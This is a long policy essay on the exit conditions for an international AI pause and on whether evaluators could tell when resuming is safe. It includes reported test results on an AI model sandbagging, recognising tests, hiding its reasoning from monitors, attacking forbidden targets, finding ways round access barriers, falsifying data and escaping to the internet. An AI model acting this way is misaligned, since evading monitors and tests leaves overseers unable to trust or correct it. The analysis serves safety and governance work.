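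A withdrawal clause lets one country leave a treaty, usually after it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Governments like these clauses because they make signing less risky, but they are easy to abuse because each government judges its own reasons. North Korea used such a clause to announce its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still don't accept that it has left.

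#### Signs that AI has become safer

Members could take a long period without serious AI incidents as a sign that they could relax. There would still be incidents to count during a pause, because people would keep using existing models. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so more than half of the count depended on what criminals and other hostile users chose to do.

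Someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a company that wanted to lift them could hide its own incidents. It may be unclear whether the system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. Even an accurate count would mostly cover models the agreement already allows. Finke concedes that a clean record with those models may be weak evidence about stronger ones, so his medium rating for accuracy seems too high.

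The joint global project on Scher and colleagues' list would replace the race between companies with one effort that governments could slow down or stop. People could easily check whether it existed. But it would reduce the danger only indirectly, because its managers would still have to decide when it was safe to build stronger AI. Barnett and Scher imagine a similar project, like the physics laboratory CERN, running during a moratorium. That seems a better use for it than making it an exit condition.

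The project would also be easy to block. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in place by staying out. Most governments might hesitate anyway, because a successful project could become powerful compared with any one of them.

Progress in preparedness is the only type of condition that Finke rates high for accuracy. He uses *preparedness* for everything that reduces the risks, from alignment research to plans for sudden unemployment. Members could appoint a council of experts and relax the cap only with its approval, though the main difficulty is deciding what to ask the council.

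One option is to ask the council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. If ending the agreement would hardly raise that chance, the members could end it. (Finke states this condition backwards, so that the agreement would end when it was making catastrophe substantially less likely.) Governments might reject the council's answer because they cared more about unemployment than the experts did, or because they were more willing to take risks. Some might refuse to sign an agreement that gave the council so much power.

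Narrower questions would leave the council less to decide. Finke sketches several, each of which could become a condition:

- Researchers prove mathematically that a useful class of AI systems meets stated safety requirements. They would extract the algorithms that a network has learned and check them against a formal specification. Many developers treat this as unachievable.
- A highly capable system produces nothing harmful when paid testers attack it. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and none of them got harmful answers on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.
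- Researchers list all the concepts that a capable model uses and show that they explain its outputs. Nobody has agreed on how to measure success.
- Each government submits a report on how it would deal with advanced AI at home and abroad.

Finke recommends none of these in particular and thinks none would be enough alone. He expects companies to work hard to meet whatever conditions the members choose, without regard to their purpose. A developer might train a system to resist one set of attacks and leave other dangers untouched. The government reports are probably the easiest to game, because a ministry can file a plan it doesn't intend to follow.

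Finke's seven types don't include public support, the second condition in the 2025 statement, though he notes that there is little polling on AI limits outside a few countries such as the United States and Britain. The parties to a worldwide agreement that required public consent would first need a way to measure it in countries without free elections or reliable polls.

### How earlier treaties end

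Governments have written many treaties to limit dangerous technologies, and Finke examines how members can leave them or bring them to an end.

| Treaty | Planned duration | How a member can leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years or so | Two years' notice without a reason, which ends the treaty for everyone | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
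| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years at first, indefinite since 1995 | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | North Korea gave notice in 1993, reversed it, and withdrew in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | Nobody has left |
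| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985, and its Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with a possible five-year extension | Six months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The Soviet Union collapsed, and later treaties with Russia took over |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus an extension of up to five | Three months' notice, citing extraordinary events | The members extended it once, Russia suspended its participation, and it expired |
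| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | One year's notice, after the first three years | The United States left, rejoined, and gave notice again |

(Finke gives the notice period for the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

None of these treaties contains a test for deciding that members have achieved its aim and can let the whole agreement lapse, partly because the aims are permanent. Countries that agree never to make biological weapons don't expect that it will one day be safe to start. A pause on AI is supposed to end once development can safely resume, so its drafters would need such a test. The lack of precedent makes the test harder to write, but it isn't evidence that writing one is impossible.

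The treaties that ended usually did so because a powerful member had lost interest. Japan wanted a bigger navy, and President George W. Bush said the ABM Treaty prevented the United States from developing defences against missiles fired by terrorists or rogue states. New START is probably the best guide to what an expiry date does. The two governments extended it in 2021, days before it was due to expire. When the extension ran out, the limits ended, although both countries still had large nuclear arsenals.

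A treaty can also fail without anyone leaving. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which remained in force. Under the Paris Agreement, governments were due to submit new climate plans in February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by that September. This is a bad sign for an AI agreement that relies on governments to file reports.

The ozone treaties are the most useful model. In 1985 governments weren't sure enough about the science to promise specific cuts, so they committed to research. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke adapts this two-stage approach. Ozone loss was slow enough that governments could wait before limiting anything, but AI moves much faster, so he would impose the limit at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing it to be decided later.

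### Five years to write the exit

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. During that time, the members set up an organisation that proposes relaxation conditions and later judges whether the world has met them. The conditions must deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic changes to society. The members have to accept them, so the organisation can't impose terms that some governments consider far too strict or too lax. If the members can't agree by the end of year five, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A member can leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events justify it.

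#### Why four months

Finke wants the notice period to give members enough time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the cap and begins building a data centre to house them. He cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months. The fastest construction of any frontier data centre so far took around four months, so he chose a four-month notice period. An earlier study compared 86 international agreements, and most of their notice periods were longer.

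A four-month notice period would be enough only if members noticed the construction of a data centre immediately. If they discovered it two months late, the agreement would still bind them for two months after the data centre was ready. Construction may also get faster, especially if a small data centre is enough to reach the cap. Reliable chip monitoring would give governments more warning, so they could accept a longer notice period.

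Scher and colleagues' draft has a much stricter clause, which requires a departing country to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. In Finke's example, the departing country would remain bound for eight months after its rival had finished building, and would then have no large clusters to compete with. Finke wants members to be able to keep up with an outsider, whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent a race altogether.

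Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty in support, which is an odd example because any member could end that treaty on two years' notice, and Japan did. His own clause has a similar weakness, since a government willing to claim an extraordinary event is committed for only four months, not five years. If either the United States or China left, the other would probably follow.

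#### The scheme, year by year

Finke doesn't set a timetable within the five years, but events might go roughly like this:

- **Year 1.** The cap takes effect, and the members begin to set up the organisation. They have to agree on its staff, its budget and what it may ask companies to disclose.
- **Years 2 to 4.** The organisation studies how safety research progresses under the cap and drafts conditions. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which risks they fear and which remedies look promising. He expects contradictory answers at first, but thinks beliefs will converge as the risks become more obvious. He would also like AI companies to turn their existing minimum requirements for releasing a model into conditions that would be *enough* to proceed.
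- **Year 5.** The members vote. If they accept the conditions, the agreement enters a second phase, and the cap rises by a step each time the organisation finds that the world has met one of them.
- **Years 6 and 7.** If the members reject the conditions but agree to an extension, they have two more years to negotiate. Finke doesn't say whether they could extend again.

Meanwhile, the cap would get weaker. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after five years a developer could achieve as much with the permitted computation as with 243 (3<sup>5</sup>) times that amount at the start. After seven years, the multiple would be almost 2,200. Progress might well slow down, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. But even at a much slower rate,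 capabilities would keep rising before anyone had met a condition. The organisation would need the power to lower the cap too, but Finke provides only for raising it.

#### If the members can't agree in year five

Suppose one large member thinks the proposed conditions are too strict and its rival thinks they are barely strict enough. They could use the two-year extension, but they would have to agree on that too. A government that wanted to resume development could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and the cap would disappear. One possible remedy Finke mentions is to let a chosen group of members approve the next phase without the rest. This would help if a small country was causing the deadlock, but not if the United States and China were deadlocked, because no agreement would work without both.

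The prospect of a lapse would affect the negotiations long before year five ended. A government that wanted to resume development would only have to wait, so the others might offer it weaker conditions to keep any limit at all. Developers who expected a deadlock could prepare for larger training runs. Capabilities might then jump when the cap expired, just after the members had failed to agree on what safe development required.

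Letting a pause lapse by default addresses Matthew Barnett's fear that officials would keep extending it because nobody could prove AI safe. It also makes the agreement easier to sign, and five years of limits may be better than a stricter treaty that no government accepts. But both advantages depend on allowing development to resume without any evidence that the danger has fallen.

Scher and colleagues' draft continues by default, which instead gives the advantage to governments that want to keep the halt. They would only have to refuse every amendment, even if researchers had solved the problems that justified the halt. So what happens during a deadlock may matter as much as the conditions themselves. Finke's idea of gradual relaxation suggests a compromise, though he doesn't propose it himself: if the members can't agree, the cap rises by one fixed step. This would still relax the cap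 without a safety finding, but by less, and neither side would get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate.

### Does writing the conditions later answer the critics?

Finke's scheme answers part of the critics' objection. Governments would know when the first phase ended, who would draft the conditions and who had to approve them. The pause could last for decades, as the whaling ban has, only if the members kept renewing it.

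Finke recommends a type of condition that an organisation would write later, which doesn't answer Hahn's question about what researchers would have to achieve. He doesn't rate this type for accuracy or verifiability because both depend on what the organisation writes. It is the only type he can't grade on the criterion he considers most important.

Postponing the question is still reasonable if people will be better able to answer it in five years. Research during the pause could supply missing evidence, but it wouldn't settle how much risk to accept. Negotiators would have the same argument about that in year five as they would today, but with a deadline. It would make more sense to agree on an acceptable level of risk before signing, and leave the new organisation to work out what evidence would show that a system was within that level.

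Finke also describes an approach that needs no relaxation conditions. Governments could ban particular capabilities instead of large training runs, such as an AI system's ability to copy itself or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Developers could build anything that lacked those capabilities, so the ban would never need to end. But nobody has yet defined the capabilities in a way that a determined company couldn't get around, and governments would disagree about which ones were too valuable to ban. For now he prefers a cap that inspectors can check, with separate conditions for raising it.

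## Could anyone tell that it was safe to resume?

An adjudicator will need evidence that developers have met the conditions for ending a pause, whoever writes those conditions. *Capability tests* measure whether a model can do harm, and *behavioural tests* measure whether it would. A *safety case* combines both with the safeguards around the model to argue that the model is safe. The best public example is OpenAI's Astra, because the company and several outside evaluators reported on it in detail. Astra was also one reason for a pause that OpenAI began and ended that summer.

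### Can the model do harm?

In a capability test, evaluators give a model tasks that a dangerous system could complete, such as breaking into well-protected software, and try to get its best performance. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. On 7 August the company announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra met this standard. By 1 September its experts had seen the model turn unknown flaws in a well-defended browser into a working attack, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the company rated Astra Critical.

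A result like that is hard to dispute, but a model's failure to complete the tasks proves much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing report released with the model, describes its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or extra training might bring out abilities that the testers missed. Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the expert benchmark of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI cautiously counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

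A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI system then checked Astra's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags without being told to. But OpenAI concluded that if it did, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

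Capability tests are therefore better for deciding when to start a pause than when to end one. They could let developers resume work on models that are clearly too weak to do serious harm, but a decision to go ahead with a model that is strong enough to do so has to rest on other grounds. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after giving it the Critical rating, and justified the release by citing the model's behaviour and the safeguards around it.

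### Would it?

In a behavioural test, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could break a rule and watch what it does. After the July break-in, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted an easier target that they were forbidden to attack. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did.

Astra did less well on other tests. When it met an ordinary barrier, such as a message denying it access, it looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In simulated office work with deliberately confusing instructions, 3.4% of its runs had a bad outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, compared with 18.8% for Sol.

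These are large improvements. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke failures, so the percentages aren't estimates of how often Astra misbehaves in normal use. For the same reason, the company warns that a score of zero with two planted targets is only limited evidence about other tasks.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an adjudicator wants to be 95% confident that a model will commit some serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. For small values of *p*, this gives a simple rule:

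upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because *e*<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Ten thousand would be too few, because a model that fails once in 10,000 uses on average has a 37% chance of passing them all. A single failure in 30,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. If the developer then retrained the model to remove the fault, the testers would have to start counting again, because it would be a different model.

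Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may be too weak, because a model that did a million tasks a day could still fail 100 times a day. If the failure were a catastrophe, people might want the odds to be below 1 in a billion, and showing that would take three billion clean trials.

The rule also works only if the trials are representative of real use. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. Astra never did so in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. Taken alone, those runs would put the failure rate below about 1 in 6,700. But a modest change to the prompt, removing the explanation, led Astra to falsify data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or about 1 in 590, which is more than ten times that bound.

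The trials must also be independent. Testers often run each copy of a model alone, but copies may interact in real use. When OpenAI examined a sample of Sol's reasoning from the test with forbidden targets, 43% of runs included speculation about other agents and how to contact them. For Astra the figure was under 4%. If one copy can cause others to misbehave, thousands of uses might fail together, and trials of single copies can't show how likely that is.

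### When a model can tell a test from real use

If a model behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, its behaviour in tests isn't representative of its behaviour elsewhere. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. An older model, GPT-5.5, did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about whether the model was aligned. 80,000 Hours reported this finding more broadly, but Apollo was describing only its own tests of deception and sabotage.

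An awareness rate of 50% needn't be fatal by itself. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in every trial that it recognises as a test. If testers could identify those trials, they would throw them out and run more:

| Share of trials the model recognises | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30,000 |
| 50% | 60,000 |
| 99% | 3 million |
| 100% | No number is enough |

But testers don't know which row applies, because they see a model's awareness only when the model writes it down. Astra can also do far more than Sol without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave both models competition mathematics problems and didn't let them reason in writing first. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, whereas Sol reached that level only on problems that take 3.6 minutes. AISI cautions that Astra may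 have seen some of the problems in training.

A model probably recognises some kinds of test more often than others. A scenario that offers a tempting chance to do harm looks much more like a test than a routine software repair does. So the trials that testers can't use because the model recognised them are likely to be the ones an adjudicator cares about most.

To make its tests more realistic, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' coding sessions, had Astra and Sol each continue from the same point, and used another model to simulate the software's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested in 9.6% of cases. When OpenAI excluded cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is probably the best evidence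 that Astra really behaves better than Sol.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the monitor judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's reasoning generally reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's does. Some of the fall in detected misbehaviour may therefore come from Astra writing less down. Second, ordinary coding tasks rarely offer a chance to do anything catastrophic. To see what a model would do with a real opportunity to take control of something important, someone would have to give it that opportunity.

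Test awareness also makes bad results harder to interpret. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges that seemed to give it internet access by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, so it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would get hurt. AISI doesn't find this very reassuring, because models from other companies have broken rules in real environments after wrongly deciding that parts of them were simulated.

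After testing Sol in June, the evaluator METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because those models might have learned to evade detection. This sounds like the critics' complaint that no finding could justify lifting a pause, since good and bad behaviour would both count against a model.

To judge what a clean record means, an adjudicator would have to look at why the bad behaviour disappeared. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes guidance on analysing a developer's internal incidents and on assessing whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse. A clean record is good news if developers found the cause of a problem and removed it, but it may mean very little if they repeatedly penalised the visible signs. The adjudicator would therefore need the model's training history as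 well as the finished model, and even that might not be enough. OpenAI, for example, is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalise Astra's written reasoning, but it can't yet explain why Astra became so much better at controlling that reasoning during training.

### Safety cases

If testers can't establish that a model is well behaved, a developer can use a safety case to argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model isn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal, would also have developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop, so a safety case could support a decision to resume training. The paper defines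 "safe enough" only as not posing unacceptable risk.

A safety case for restarting a training run might make four claims:

1. During training, the model can do severe harm only by reaching systems outside its sealed environment.
2. It rarely tries to.
3. When it tries, the isolation usually stops it.
4. When the isolation fails, monitoring alerts staff in time to shut the run down.

Behavioural tests support the second claim, and simulated break-ins support the third and fourth. If the safeguards are strong enough, the case can hold even with considerable doubt about the model's intentions.

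Suppose a model tries to escape in 1 in 10,000 runs and the safeguards miss 1 attempt in 100. If the attempts are unrelated to the gaps in the safeguards, harm would follow in 1 run in a million. But a model that could identify where it was unmonitored might make all its attempts there. The safeguards would then miss nearly every attempt, and the risk would rise to about 1 in 10,000.

The evidence on Astra's safeguards is mixed. When OpenAI told the model to attack the forbidden target, a monitor that could see all its reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. A similar monitor caught nearly all of Astra's attempts at sabotage in a copy of OpenAI's own systems. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well, and Astra sometimes avoided setting off the most urgent kind of alert.

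Monitoring also has to be switched on. METR estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the relevant agent activity inside OpenAI was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. If a quarter of the activity is unmonitored and misbehaviour is spread evenly, even a perfect monitor would miss a quarter of the misbehaviour. METR's estimate describes the system in July, and OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all internal uses of frontier models that involve tools.

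OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before it goes to the public. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure that a model is aligned. After release, it relies more on alignment. This order is sensible, but it makes the decision to release a model depend most on evidence that the model is aligned, which is the evidence that weakens most when models can tell they are being tested.

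A safety case also applies to a single model. An argument based on reading Sol's reasoning would have been much weaker for Astra, which came out only months later. OpenAI writes in Astra's system card that it won't accept further losses of this kind "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit there.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted some of its frontier training twice in 2026 and restarted it both times, so the company found grounds for resuming. Anthropic delayed one stage of its work.

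| Pause | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exit test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The July break-in, then signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New safety and security requirements in place | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | AI agents tried to break out, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they found | OpenAI |
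| Anthropic, from November | No incident, according to the company | Pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks | None reported | Anthropic |

#### OpenAI's summer pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the first halt. Immediately after the break-in, the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work and let some resume under tighter controls, so research never stopped completely. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

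OpenAI used the time to isolate its training environments better and to monitor more of them. Under the new rules, if the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This is a very small conditional pause with a clear trigger, in which whoever wants to continue has to show that it is safe.

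OpenAI kept its largest run paused for longer. On 18 August it wanted smaller runs to provide "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the large run on 28 August, and *Path to Astra* gives the new safety and security requirements as the reason. That account includes test results for Astra but none from the smaller runs, so outsiders know that OpenAI tightened its rules but not what it learned about the models it was about to train further.

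#### OpenAI's September pause

The second halt began after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. NDTV dates this to 2 September, which is probably a misprint for 20 September, because Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

This time OpenAI used a harder exit test, in which teams of AI agents tried to escape from the sealed environments. They found previously unknown flaws, some in software written by other organisations. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company repaired the flaws before resuming and now bars internet access during this training. OpenAI concluded that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". An attack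 on the repairs is better evidence than a completed checklist. But "trivially" sets a low standard, because a more determined or more capable model might still find a way out.

OpenAI had used a simpler test in July, before letting employees use another model again. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. Because a replay like this covers only known faults, it can show that a company has dealt with them but can't reveal others.

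The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Either the summer repairs had left a fault in place or later work had introduced one. OpenAI contained the incident quickly enough that the model gained only limited access, so the new monitoring may have helped. But an adjudicator should still expect to reimpose a pause sometimes, even when the decision to lift it was reasonable.

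#### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic told TechCrunch that its six-week delay to pre-training had nothing to do with a safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The delay provides extra time, but it will end on schedule whatever researchers find, so it doesn't show how to tell when resuming is safe. OpenAI's treatment of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is closer to a pause with an exit condition. In November the company named Astra as a model that it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

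### What the outside reviewers checked

Two outside researchers were working at OpenAI during the summer pause, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. Between 21 July and 11 August they examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

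OpenAI later told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness affecting its working safeguards. They hadn't verified the fixes when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training had resumed. They had also assessed the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. So their review is good evidence about the earlier system, but it doesn't establish that the later one was good enough to justify resuming.

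METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which the company could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system* notes that METR and Redwood never intended the pilot to fully inform the public. These terms were reasonable for a first attempt at this kind of access, but an adjudicator deciding whether to lift a pause would need much better ones.

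### From a leaking test environment to loss of control

OpenAI's two pauses are good evidence that a finding can end a halt. The company identified a fault, repaired it and resumed work. But the fault was in the environment around the model, where engineers could locate the gap, close it and send agents to attack it again. If people paused because a future model might pursue its own goals and hide them, the fault would be in the model's weights. Researchers have no reliable way to find such a fault or to confirm that training has removed it.

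OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reflected this difference. It made cybersecurity a "tracked" risk because the company had mature tests for it. Sandbagging, undermining safeguards and spreading without human help are closer to what people mean by loss of control. OpenAI put these in a separate research category because they didn't yet meet all its criteria for tracking, which included being measurable. The summer pause could therefore refer to a written threshold for dangerous hacking ability, whereas a pause over loss of control would have had no equivalent threshold.

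Part of the lesson still applies. METR divides its advice on assessing loss of control into three areas: alignment, control, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Control concerns whether a developer's own agents could do serious harm undetected. Evaluators can test for this in much the same way that OpenAI tested its repairs, by assuming that the agents are hostile and attacking the safeguards. An adjudicator could then relax the pause by one step, allowing a single training run in a sealed environment without first establishing that the model was aligned. Approving a release on the same evidence would be harder, because a released model works on a huge number of computers that the developer doesn't control.

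Even this limited approach gets harder as models improve. OpenAI tests its containment with its strongest models, but the training run it wants to resume is meant to produce a stronger one. A sealed environment that contains the current models may not contain the new one. Increasing capability in small steps would reduce this problem, because each new model would be only slightly stronger than the models that had tested its environment.

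### Who could judge independently?

In both of its pauses, OpenAI itself decided whether its repairs were sufficient. It knew its systems better than anyone else, and it accepted what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it also had a strong commercial reason to decide that the work was finished. There is no sign that it resumed in bad faith, though a company that had resumed too early might have published almost the same statements.

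OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether a model can advance, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. Both can restrain a team that is in a hurry, but they belong to the organisation that benefits from going ahead, and the company can change the rules they apply. Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it weakened its own promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

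Outside evaluators are more independent, but so far developers have largely controlled what they can see and for how long. Apollo, for example, had three days with Astra, and AISI had too little time to complete its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. An adjudicator could avoid this by refusing to start the clock until evaluators had the access they needed. Companies reasonably worry that evaluators working on their premises might take secrets to rivals, but evaluators could accept a legal duty of confidentiality and still be free to publish their verdict.

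A government body could have the authority that private evaluators lack. In the United States the obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already tests models. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation proposed making CAISI's evaluation of the most capable models mandatory, but the company wanted CAISI to recommend precautions, "not to approve or block deployments", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. CAISI would supply evidence, and the company would still decide whether to deploy. Dean Ball, who debated Tegmark, approved of civilian testing that wouldn't turn into a licensing system. 80,000 Hours would go further and have an independent auditor or government body set and enforce the limits, because companies now set their own and can change them whenever they like.

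An independent judge would also need measurements that don't depend on the company. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed basing the industry's first shared limit on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested measuring models' capability with *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between developers and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

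Independence wouldn't improve the evidence. A government inspector or one of the expert councils in proposed treaties would have had as much trouble as Apollo in telling whether Astra was behaving well only because it had noticed a test. But an inspector can check whether a company has repaired a known weakness, and one with the power to keep a halt in place could have insisted on verifying OpenAI's fixes before training resumed on 1 October.

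## What does each year of delay cost, and what does it buy?

An inspector who can extend a pause also has to decide when to stop waiting for better evidence. Each extra month may make the next model safer, but it also delays any good that model would do. Some critics think a pause makes resuming development more dangerous. If they are right, even a pause with a clear exit condition could do more harm than good.

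### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, set out this argument in 2023, in the same Effective Altruism Forum debate week as Matthew Barnett. She thought governments were unlikely to agree on a worldwide pause, and that enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny. So most of her predictions are about the kind of pause she considered realistic, in which some Western countries stop and others carry on. She expected such a pause to increase the risk of catastrophe in three ways.

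A pause would hold back safety research. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited alignment researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. She didn't see jailbreaks, in which users trick a model into saying something harmful, as evidence against this, because people can trick a well-meaning person too. She also pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose model to study. They worked mostly on theory and toy experiments, and she thought very little of it helped.

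A pause would also make progress less gradual. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, researchers can use well-tested older models to help align the new one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps, which leave no time to notice and correct mistakes. She expected gradual progress by default, because each increase in computing power brings smaller gains, but feared that ending a pause would cause a jump.

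Finally, the work would move to countries that hadn't paused. The researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories there, perhaps remotely, and illegal projects would rent computing power abroad. As those countries caught up, the pausing governments would come under pressure to lift every limit at once, and doing so would cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Belrose's case depends on her optimism about alignment. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because researchers can read and change every weight, which no parent can do with a child's brain. Because training adjusts the weights to improve the model's score, she expected it to remove any secret plan that didn't help.

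Events since then have weakened this argument. OpenAI can read all of Astra's weights but still can't explain why the model became so much better at controlling its written reasoning. A harmful plan can also raise a model's score, as the July break-in was meant to do, and training that rewarded such results would make the behaviour more likely.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Belrose was probably right that safety researchers would have learned little from a long pause at GPT-4's level. A pause that began in 2026 would leave them with much more to do. For example, they could study why Sol attacked forbidden targets, or improve agent monitoring, without training a stronger model.

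But some problems become serious only in a newer model. For example, OpenAI's monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate sandbagging but little of Astra's. If researchers had spent a two-year pause perfecting ways to read Sol's reasoning, those methods would have been much less useful on Astra.

This is good evidence that safety methods can stop working from one model to the next, though it comes from a single pair of models. It doesn't show that building Astra was the best way to find that out. By building it, OpenAI discovered the weakness in its monitoring but created a model that is harder to monitor. That tradeoff makes sense if somebody would soon have built such a model anyway, but much less if everyone could have waited.

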